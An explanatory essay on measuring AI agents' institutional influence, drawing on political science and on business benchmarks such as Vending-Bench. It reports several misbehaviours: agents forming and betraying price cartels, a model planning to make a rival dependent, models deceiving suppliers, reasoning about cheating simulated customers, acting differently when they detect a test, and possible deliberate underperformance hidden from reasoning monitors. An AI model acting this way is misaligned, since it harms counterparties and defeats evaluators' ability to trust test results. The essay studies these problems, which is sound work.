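# Why sandboxed capability tests struggle to measure an AI's capacity for institutional influence

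## What is institutional influence, and how is it measured in people and organisations?

Institutional influence is the ability to change what people and organisations do through money, allies and legal standing, without physical force. Companies, charities, trade unions and rich individuals all have some of it. AI systems have begun to act through the same channels, because language models now work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a web browser and a payment card. Researchers who assess AI systems for dangerous abilities want to know how much influence a given system could gain. Most of their tests take place in closed environments, which suit abilities that produce something checkable, such as working code. Influence consists of what other people do, so it leaves no such product to check. Political scientists worked for decades on how to measure it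 before anyone wanted to measure it in AI systems.

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, took a three-year lease on premises in San Francisco and told an AI agent called Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It also bungled staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders in its first two weeks, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Good Morning America's early figures showed about $15,000 spent on stock, $2,000 in revenue and rent of around $7,500 a month. By August 2026 the shop had still not made a profit.

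That month Luna recommended its first dismissal, of a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so staff at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Humans at the company reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out, as they had to, because Andon Labs, not the agent, is the legal employer of everyone in the shop (Fortune, 2026).

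Luna's story includes all three components of the definition, to different degrees. Money is what an agent can earn, hold and spend. Luna received a lot of it but earned little. Allies are people, organisations or other AI agents that act in an agent's favour, voluntarily or for reward. Luna's staff loosely fit that description because they stock its shelves for pay, though Andon Labs guarantees the pay. Legal standing is the ability to own property, enter contracts, hold permits and sue, in one's own name or through a company or a person. (Lawyers use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a particular case.) Luna has no legal standing of its own and relies on Andon Labs'. An agent can also use one component to gain another. Money pays for a lawyer, a company can open a bank account, and a friend in the relevant office may speed up a permit.

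Capability is what a system can do when it tries, with good tools and prompting, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Luna gave the worker who kept arriving late warnings and extra training for months, while Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Luna may tend towards leniency, which is a matter of propensity, or it may have been unable to keep track of its own policy, which is a matter of capability. The second explanation seems more likely because Luna recommended dismissal once it had found the policy again, although Andon Labs' question was rather leading.

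Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance from a model, through better prompts, better tools or further training. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a deal, request or application, such as a customer, supplier, landlord or official. A sandbox is a closed test environment where actions have no effect on the outside world, so the tester has to simulate the counterparties.

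### What a test result licenses

A model that passes a capability test has shown that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of the model. In their example from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The original 5% was therefore mostly a result of the tools.

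A failed test can still be evidence of a limit on a model's abilities if the tester makes several assumptions. One is that the model was trying. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Another is that the tester drew out the model's abilities almost as well as anyone, including the model itself, could later. When the concern is misuse by criminals, testers need only be better than the criminals at drawing out dangerous abilities, but a model acting on its own account might use abilities that no tester found. The tester must also assume that the model could not learn a missing skill during a real task from the material available to it, and that the test resembles the world in the ways that matter for success.

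Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of extra testing can overcome these problems within current methods. That may be too absolute for narrow skills. If several well-equipped teams spent months failing to get a model to do one well-defined task, most people would rightly think it less likely that the model could do it. That still falls short of establishing a bound, though, and for influence the conclusion depends most on the assumption of resemblance, which has the least support.

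Even the lower bound is less reliable for influence. An exploit that works on a real copy of a program inside a sandbox will also work outside it on the same program in the same configuration. But if an agent persuades a simulated landlord to cut the rent, the tester knows only that the agent can persuade that simulation. This gives a lower bound on the agent's influence over real landlords only if they are at least as easy to persuade, and an agreeable language model may be easier to persuade than a person with a mortgage to pay. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point with exam questions. A system that answers 60% of a standard set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set. A simulation can also understate the agent's influence, because the real world offers routes to success that the tester did not include.

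### Power as a difference in probabilities

A direct measurement of influence would look at the counterparty's behaviour. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic proposal for one in *The Concept of Power* (1957), starting from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In his example, a man on a street corner "commands" all drivers to keep to the right, and they all do, yet nobody would credit him with power over them. When a policeman orders traffic to turn at a junction where most of it goes straight ahead, and it turns, he evidently does have power. The drivers comply fully in both cases, and the difference is what they would have done anyway.

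Dahl turned this into a number, which he called M, from the German *Macht*. In words:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks politely, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so M is zero and he has no power over Jones by that means. If he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise have done. M is negative when A's attempt makes B less likely to do it, as when a son reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

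The number is of little use by itself, so Dahl wanted a statement of power to also include its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (how A uses them) and its scope (which of B's actions they affect). In the San Francisco shop, the base is Andon Labs' money, lease and reputation, the means are a job advertisement and an offer, and the scope is someone coming to work behind the counter.

The second probability is harder to measure. Watching A act and B respond provides evidence only about the first. What B would have done if A had kept quiet is a counterfactual, so the observer has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the behaviour of similar people whom A left alone or a trial that randomly decides whom A approaches. A sandbox makes this easier because the tester can rerun the simulation from the same starting point without the agent's message and see what the simulated person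 does. With enough runs, the tester can estimate both probabilities to any desired precision, but only for a simulated B.

For an AI agent, the evaluator must also choose a counterfactual. If the agent offers a shop job with guaranteed pay in a large city, somebody will very likely take it. Compared with making no offer at all, M is close to 1, but it would be close to 1 for almost any employer with the same money and company behind it. This comparison measures the agent and its backers together. To measure what the model contributed, the evaluator has to hold the base fixed, giving the same budget and company to a different model or a human manager. Both quantities are legitimate, and a report on a test should state which one it gives.

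Dahl added that A's action must come before B's response, a condition that is harder to apply than it sounds. He imagined a corporation whose president announces policies and is instantly obeyed by the top officials, although every policy first came to him from the head of the sales department. The dismissal at Andon Market is partly similar. Luna made its recommendation before the dismissal, but only after a question from Andon Labs. A record that began with the recommendation would overstate Luna's influence.

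Dahl also did not think that M could rank everyone on a single scale. He could get each of ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could get about half the students who parked near his office to respect the time limit. He saw no valid way to settle who had more power, because scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability do not combine into one figure. Any single "influence score" for an AI model would hide a decision about how to weigh these factors against each other. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes how James March, whose work Dahl drew on, tabulated the outcome of every combination of choices by two roles. In such a table, the effect of one role's choice can depend on what the other does.

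Dahl first tried the measure with March and a third colleague, ranking 34 United States senators by their influence over the Senate's votes on foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. The formula required a record of what each senator did before a vote, but no such record existed, so they treated the vote itself as a sign of the senator's earlier efforts. Dahl called the resulting flaw the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position, guesses which way the majority will go and votes with it would top the ranking, though the Senate has power over him and he has none over it. If a tester counts accepted recommendations, an AI agent could score well in the same way, by recommending what its counterparties were already about to do.

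Dahl did not conclude that the concept was useless. He ended the article with a dialogue between a sceptic and a theorist. The sceptic proposes dropping the word "power" and keeping only the various practical measures. The theorist answers that researchers may have to live with defective measures, but that with a formal standard they can at least see where the defects are.

### Agendas and wants

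Other political scientists objected that studies of decisions miss a good deal of power. In the 1960s Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to the power to keep a matter from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes later added that power can shape what people want, so that they never feel the conflict. The formula can cover both kinds of power, since x can be "the council never discusses the permit rule" or "the customer comes to prefer this supplier", but data on decisions can miss them.

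A researcher who starts from a list of decisions will miss influence over the agenda. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the example of a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. An observer might conclude that the interest groups were ineffective, even though they had shaped the text before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it. Officials may also give way in advance. Dür thinks it likely that the Commission anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural policy, in which case the lobbies prevail without having to act. To detect this kind of influence, researchers have to find out which proposals people considered and dropped.

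Influence over what people want creates a different problem. Interviews after the event give the wrong answer because the person affected will sincerely deny being influenced. The researcher needs a record of what B wanted before A came along, but in a long relationship there may be no clear "before". Sandboxes leave little room for either kind of influence, because the tester usually decides what is up for decision and writes down what the simulated people want, often in a few lines of instructions, before the test begins.

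### Holdings and influence

Counting money, shares or votes can be a misleading way to measure influence, although it is easier than observing influence directly. Voting bodies show why, because their rules are simple enough to analyse exactly. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, used game theory to assess how a legislature's rules divide power among its members before anyone knows how they will vote. Their method considers every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one member is pivotal, meaning that member's votes bring the total to the number required, the quota. A member's share of power is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal.

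Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, uses what he calls a famous example, a body of three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99 | the member with 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51 | the member with 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99 | the member with 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | the member with 50 |
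| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51 | the member with 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | the member with 50 |

The shares of power are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The member with 49 votes has exactly as much power as the member with one, since each can win only together with the largest member. Small changes in holdings can also have large effects on power. If one vote moves from the largest member to the smallest, the votes become 49, 49 and 2. Any two members can then win and each has a third of the power, so losing a fiftieth of its votes has halved the largest member's power. If the smallest member's one vote instead goes to the largest, the largest has 51 votes and decides everything.

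The index is limited because it treats all orders as equally likely, whereas real members have allies. If the holder of the single vote always sides with the largest member, those two control every decision and the 49 votes have no effect. So the index measures the power that the rules give a position, which alliances can change. For an assessor of AI, the main lesson is that money can be a poor measure of influence, since an agent with a small stake in the right place may matter more than one with a large stake elsewhere. Similarly, Dür reports that in a project on 98 policy issues in the United States, a lobbying group's financial resources were a weak predictor of its success.

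### How researchers estimate the influence of lobbyists

Lobbying is probably the closest human parallel to the institutional influence that AI assessors want to measure. Organisations with money, friends and legal rights try to change what officials do, and outsiders try to work out how far they succeeded. Dür sorts the methods for doing this into three groups.

Process tracing reconstructs the chain of events from what a group wanted, through whom it met and how they responded, to the outcome. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that a club of industrialists, the European Round Table, helped bring about the Single European Act. Her evidence was the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. Researchers can use the method to weigh rival explanations in detail, but it tends to underestimate influence because private conversations leave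 gaps in the evidence, and a strict researcher will then find no influence. Interviews fill these gaps badly, since lobbyists like to claim an impact and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them. Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging how influential a group was. In one case that Dür cites, a group of oil companies fended off an oil-pollution compensation fund that it had vehemently opposed, yet the study judged the group not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions.

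The second method is to survey people about "attributed influence", with groups rating themselves or each other, or experts rating them all. These surveys are fairly cheap and cover every channel of influence at once, since a respondent rating a group will think of its campaigns as well as its private meetings. But they measure reputation. In European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of the campaign groups.

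Preference attainment, the third method, skips the process and compares the outcome with what each actor wanted. It can pick up influence that nobody saw, and it works across hundreds of cases. A large example is Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*. They took 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission had put forward between 2008 and 2010 and held 95 interviews, of 70 minutes on average, with the officials responsible. The interviews yielded 112 disputed issues and the positions of 1,043 non-state actors, 651 of them business interests. For each issue the officials placed every actor on a line from 0 to 100. They also placed the final outcome and the "reversion point", meaning where policy would have stood without new legislation. An actor's success is then

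success = |x − RP| − |x − O|

where x is the actor's ideal position, RP the reversion point and O the outcome. A positive score means that the decision moved policy towards the actor.

One issue was limits on car tyre noise. Manufacturers wanted no change, which put both their ideal position and the reversion point at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100. The outcome was 75. The manufacturers' score is 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups' score is 100 − 25 = 75.

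Over the whole sample, citizen groups won on 65% of their issues and lost on 12%, while business won on 39% and lost on 44%. These results depend heavily on the baseline. On the typical issue, business stood closer to the final outcome than the citizen groups did, so a plain measure of distance would have made business the winner. Business scores worse because it started near the reversion point and policy then moved away. The reversion point serves as the baseline here, as the second probability does in Dahl's formula.

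The data look sound. Where interest groups had also submitted position papers, the researchers checked 251 of the officials' placements against them and found close agreement. It is harder to establish what caused an actor's success. Dür and colleagues write of "success" rather than "influence" because an actor may get what it wants by luck. They explain the pattern by noting that the Commission has an interest in producing regulation and proposes measures that are likely to pass, while citizen groups frequently want more regulation. If so, a citizen group could score well without doing anything. The study also begins when the Commission makes its proposal, so it leaves out whatever business kept off the agenda earlier, as the researchers acknowledge.

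Dür suggests combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, though he admits that it is unclear what to do when they disagree. None of the methods easily captures the influence of a group that seems to achieve nothing because it put its effort into preventing something worse. Process tracing should work better in one respect with AI agents than with lobbyists, because an agent's logs can record every message it sent and every step it took. But the reasons why the landlord or the official said yes remain just as hard to find as they are with lobbyists.

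### Power as the range of goals within reach

Computer scientists have a definition of their own, which avoids the question of who persuaded whom. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. It consists of a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A goal is a function R that assigns a reward to every state. For a given goal and starting state s there is a best attainable total of rewards, V(s, R), in which later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. Turner and colleagues average this over many goals:

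POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, if each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck permanently in one state, such as "switched off", receives 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can choose the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. Having more options therefore gives an agent more POWER. From this, Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being switched off.

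This definition explains why money matters to an agent that has not yet decided what to buy, which Dahl's formula does not. But it cannot be used to measure influence in a society. Someone would have to list the states of that society and the probability of every transition between them, and much of what drives those transitions is the behaviour of other people, who learn, form expectations and change their minds about the agent. They would then have to find the best course of action for each of a great many goals. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal behaviour in finite models, but note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complex environments. The result also depends on which goals are included in the average. For example, if the only goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER.

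Under this definition, POWER belongs to a state, and any agent in that state has the same amount, because the formula assumes perfect play. Real agents differ in how much they can make of the same position. In a sandbox, where someone has written all the rules, a tester could at least try to compute the POWER of a position and then measure how much of it a particular model uses. That calculation requires a full set of rules, which nobody has outside a sandbox.

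Influence, then, is a relation that depends on the agent, its counterparties, its position (its money, allies and rights, and the rules in force) and time, since people take time to respond and holdings build up. In a sandbox, the tester writes the counterparties and sets the starting position and the timing, so only the model changes between runs. This is a reasonable way to compare two models under one set of conditions, but it doesn't show how either would fare under others, and conditions can matter a great deal. In the data of Dür and colleagues, business interests scored an average of −2.64 where the European Parliament had an equal say in the legislation. Under the other procedure, mainly cases where Parliament was only consulted, they scored 23.59. The two procedures cover different subjects, so the rules may not account for the whole gap, but a study of only one procedure would have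 given a very different estimate of what business can achieve than a study of only the other.

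## What does a simulated business test measure, and what does it leave out?

Before Andon Labs opened its shop in San Francisco, it tested AI agents on *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending machine that an agent has to run at a profit (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Backlund and Petersson, the company's founders, mainly wanted to know whether models stay coherent over a very long task made up of easy steps. They also presented the benchmark as a test of the ability to acquire capital, which an AI would need in many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers. Money seems the easiest part of influence to simulate, because a program can track a bank balance.

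### Formulas and language models

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It has email, a search engine, a place to keep notes and a helper program that does the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. If the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

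To find stock, the agent searches the real web for wholesalers near its address and emails them, but the emails never reach the wholesalers. If the email address is real, the software looks up the company, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replies the next morning as if it were the company. The agent can ask for a price list or haggle. Once it sends an order with quantities, a delivery address and an account number, the goods arrive a few days later.

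The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o makes up three numbers, which the program stores: the sales on an ordinary day, a reference price, and the price elasticity, which is how sharply sales react when the price moves away from the reference. The program then works out each day's sales:

sales = base sales × price factor × day of the week × month × weather × variety

The simulation adds some random noise to sales and caps them at the machine's stock. Suppose a drink has base sales of ten a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5, and that sales fall linearly as the price rises. Charging $2.40, which is 20% above the reference, then cuts sales by 30%, to seven. If the agent pays its supplier $1 a can, its daily profit falls slightly, from $10 to $9.80. If it pays $1.50, profit rises from $5 to $6.30. So the best price depends on how well the agent bargained. The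 simulation doesn't model customers' memory of past prices or their loyalty to the machine.

In November 2025 Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of its *Vending-Bench* test. It lasts a simulated year, whereas the original stopped after 2,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, while the original also counted unsold stock. Some suppliers now cheat, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Commerce Bench* that language models still play the suppliers and make up the prices and demand figures. An agent's bargaining results therefore reflect its skill against another language model.

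### The scores and the $63,000 estimate

In the first tests, with five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 and o3-mini with $907. GPT-4o ended with $335, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually because the agent treated a delivery as having arrived when it was still on its way.

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have also risen, though they are not comparable with these. Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By September GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers three more models tested that month, reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

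Opus 5.5 was not the first new model to make less money than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 when run at its maximum reasoning effort, and a lower setting narrowed the gap but did not close it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that the extra reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its history more often and forgot more. A tester who used only the highest setting would have underestimated the model.

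Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concludes in its summary *Vending-Bench 2* that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The human figure in this comparison, roughly $63,000, is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in the simulated year, not the score of a person who played. The estimate implies a profit of about $171 a day, against $41 for GPT-6 Astra, but someone who had to discover the suppliers, prices and seasons from scratch might earn far less. In Backlund and Petersson's paper, one person played the original version for five hours, got through 67 simulated days and scored $844. Neither figure shows what competent people would typically earn in Vending-Bench 2, so the gap between models and people on this test is unknown.

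### Agents against agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they had human pseudonyms. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so agents can profit from agreeing to keep prices up, and an agent can profit even more by breaking the agreement.

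In that round, all three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch. A one-cent difference is enough to win most of the sales in this simulation, but on a real street many people would use the nearest machine. Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces. It also gives Opus 5's result in the competition as $11,182, but that was its score when it played alone.

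Futurism reported that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, organised a price cartel and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 initiated every price agreement, while Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never accepted any. Fable 5 also planned to sell stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Of the three models, Fable 5 was the most active in seeking influence over its rivals but earned the least, so its bank balance was a poor guide to what it had got them to do.

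None of the three September 2026 models colluded across four games, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Assessors can learn something about influence from the Arena that they can't learn from the solo game, because the counterparties really are the AI agents they appear to be, and AI agents can be allies. When a rival accepts a price floor and raises its prices, one agent may really have changed what another does. A tester could calculate Dahl's M for the proposal by replaying the game with and without the email. Andon Labs counts cartels but doesn't make this comparison. Vending-Bench agents are also told to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do under ordinary instructions.

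### Other simulated businesses

When a language model plays a supplier in a business test, its prices vary from run to run, and an eloquent agent may talk it below its minimum price. The test would then measure skill at manipulating chatbots. Fan and colleagues built E-Commerce Bench, a simulated year of online retail, to avoid these problems. Fixed rules settle every price, concession and refusal, and a language model only puts them into words. One supplier quotes 149.81 yuan for an item with a market price of 199.75 and will not go below 101.27, a limit the agent never sees. If the agent concedes quickly, the supplier becomes firmer. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent and may charge for worthless memberships, deliver too little or send defective goods.

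Fan and colleagues also score separate skills, which reveals differences that the final balance alone would hide. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into 1,431,425, more than any of the other 17 models, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made a middling profit.

The drawback of this design is that an agent can influence a supplier only through its offers. Charm, threats and good arguments have no effect on the price. Vending-Bench may overstate how much an agent can sway a wholesaler, while E-Commerce Bench removes most of that influence. Neither measures how easily real wholesalers make concessions.

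*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates demand more realistically, basing it on each product's real order history over a year. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and chooses from 98,843 products taken from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each sale ties up cash at once, but refunds and bad reviews come later, so the agent has to trace a bad outcome back to an earlier decision. Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each in two agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools and memory), with three runs per combination, for 48 runs in total. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes framework, ended with an average of 59,460 yuan, which was 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people with no e-commerce experience.

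Unlike the $63,000 figure, this comparison uses people who actually played, though only three of them. Part of the gap seems to come from persistence. The people used the shop's tools 8,311 times on average, while twelve of the sixteen combinations of model and framework used them fewer than 1,400 times. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining chances to act. But persistence alone doesn't explain the result. A simple script that checked the shop every day and refilled empty listings ended with 24,480 yuan, far less than the people but more than six of the sixteen combinations.

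The framework also made a large difference. Qwen3.7-Max ended with only 20,660 yuan in the simpler framework, about a third of what it made in Hermes. The 27.3% therefore measures a model together with its tools, much as GPT-4 Turbo's 5% did in Barnett and Thiergart's computer security example, and a better framework might raise it further.

In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent manages a startup for a simulated year, assigning employees, choosing contracts and paying a growing payroll, while some clients act against its interests. Only three of twelve models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. Running an organisation is closer to institutional influence than filling a vending machine, but the clients follow fixed rules and there are no suppliers to bargain with. The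 test can therefore show that an agent picks good contracts, but not whether a client would trust it with a better one.

### What the designer has to foresee

In all these simulations, a designer decides in advance how demand responds, what the rules are, whom the agent can meet and what it can buy. Even ordinary business growth depends on these choices. E-Commerce Bench limits an agent to four stores and caps what each store and each product category can sell in a day. For one accessory on a Saturday with a promotion, the rest of the formula gave expected sales of 128.2 units, and the caps cut this to nine. Real markets have limits too, so a simulation needs some, but the designer's choice of limits largely determines how rich the best agent can become.

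Agents have already tried actions that the simulation's designers left out. In one early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on its location, looked into permits for a new site and tried to get an employer identification number, a US tax identifier for businesses. In another, it declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson reasonably treat both runs as failures, because the agent's real problem was that it had not stocked the vending machine properly. But a business acquires legal standing partly through permits and tax numbers, and can use that standing when it goes to the authorities. The sandbox contained no tax office or FBI, so the quality of an application or report could not have affected the agent's earnings.

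An agent in the original Vending-Bench could not lower its daily fee by organising the city's vending operators into a lobby group. Only wholesalers answer email, there is no council to lobby, and the fee is a constant in the program. Anything the agent spent on the campaign would lower its score, although a real company that succeeded at this might have more influence than one that sold more drinks.

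A tester could have a language model simulate the missing parts, so that the operators reply, the council holds a hearing and the fee comes down. The result would then depend on how readily the model has its characters agree. But the tester is partly trying to learn how likely a real council is to give way to such a group. A designer who already knew that probability could write it into the simulation, but would no longer need the simulation to estimate it.

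Designers can add routes to influence as they think of them. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) includes social media in a 500-day startup simulation. The Arena lets agents trade with one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 was assigned a retail role but used this trading to try to become a wholesaler. That strategy could work because the program already allowed agents to trade.

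Real records can replace some of what a simulation's designers would otherwise invent. In a talk titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' real cafes and shops into repeatable tests. But a history contains only people's responses to what the original agent did, so it soon stops showing how they would respond to a new agent that acts differently. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models choose their own businesses and look for real customers, so the test's designers don't need to specify demand.

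### When the model knows it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was common in the Vending-Bench runs. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. When it considered fixing prices, it noted a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not forbid coordination, and went ahead. Another time, it declined to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks that Opus 4.8 behaved well mostly out of fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

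In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, according to the Chinese report 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). When a supplier went bust it suspected a set-up, and when a customer complained it suspected an exam question. It was partly right, since the benchmark's description mentions suppliers that cheat or go out of business. Fable 5.2 bargained weakly, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

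It is hard to tell from this how awareness affected the score. Knowing how demand works should help an agent set prices. Suspicion should protect it from fraud, but may also make it order too little. The weak bargaining might have had another cause, since Opus 4.8 had accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. To find out, a tester would have to run the same model in several versions of the simulation with the recognisable details changed. Fan and colleagues took a small step in this direction by giving their sales promotions fictional names, because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival might set prices from memory.

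A possible way round the problem is to use a setting that would cost more to fake than any tester would pay, so that a model has less reason to doubt it. A model has good reason to doubt a year of emails from wholesalers, which a tester could fake cheaply. A shop with a lease, staff, deliveries and hundreds of passing strangers would be expensive to fake, so an agent that runs one should take it as real.

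The agent never sees the lease itself. It sees text, and perhaps camera images, through software the tester controls, and language models have made convincing text easy to produce. A detail that would be expensive to fake is evidence of a real business only if the agent can check it through a channel the tester can't alter, and a sandbox by definition closes off such channels. A model that has read about simulated shops may also doubt that a real shop is real, and hold back there as well.

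The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and co-authors respond to the worry that a model may know it is being tested. They argue that a success shows the capability whether or not the model knew. This seems right for skills that a model exercises on its own. If an agent keeps accurate accounts for a simulated year, it can keep accurate accounts, whether or not it thought the year was real. The argument is weaker when the success depended on knowing the test. An agent that prices well because it remembers the structure of the demand formula has an advantage it would not have in a real market. The argument also doesn't address the differences between simulated counterparties and real ones.

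The reply also applies only to capability. Fable 5's reasoning about the skipped payment shows that the model can think of cheating a customer, but it is poor evidence of what the model would do to a customer it believed was real.

The reply does not help with failures. Fable 5.2 could have finished twelfth because it runs businesses badly, because it is capable but saw traps everywhere, or because it chose to do badly, and the final balance would look the same. The Chinese report describes excessive caution, which fits the first two explanations better than the third. This ambiguity matters because an assessor who wants to call a model too weak to gain influence has to rely on its failures.

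Deliberate underperformance would be especially hard to spot in a business simulation. In a mathematics exam, testers can notice a strong model missing easy questions. An agent running a business could end the year with a mediocre balance by placing slightly small orders and bargaining a little weakly, which are mistakes that agents doing their best also make. Testers can read the agent's written reasoning, but a model that wanted to hide its intentions might keep them out of it. Testers can also train the model further on the simulation. If a little training raised its balance sharply, the model had probably been hiding ability, though it might simply have learned the simulation's quirks. If the balance stayed low, that would be some evidence of a real limit, unless the model was also resisting the training.

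## How have AI agents done with real money and real customers?

In spring 2025, Andon Labs moved from a simulated vending machine to a real one. It and Anthropic set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments, and let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, looked for products online, set prices, kept notes and took requests from employees over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs charged the agent by the hour for restocking.

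Claudius sold to real customers who spent their own money, but it bought its stock in something close to a sandbox. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling it.

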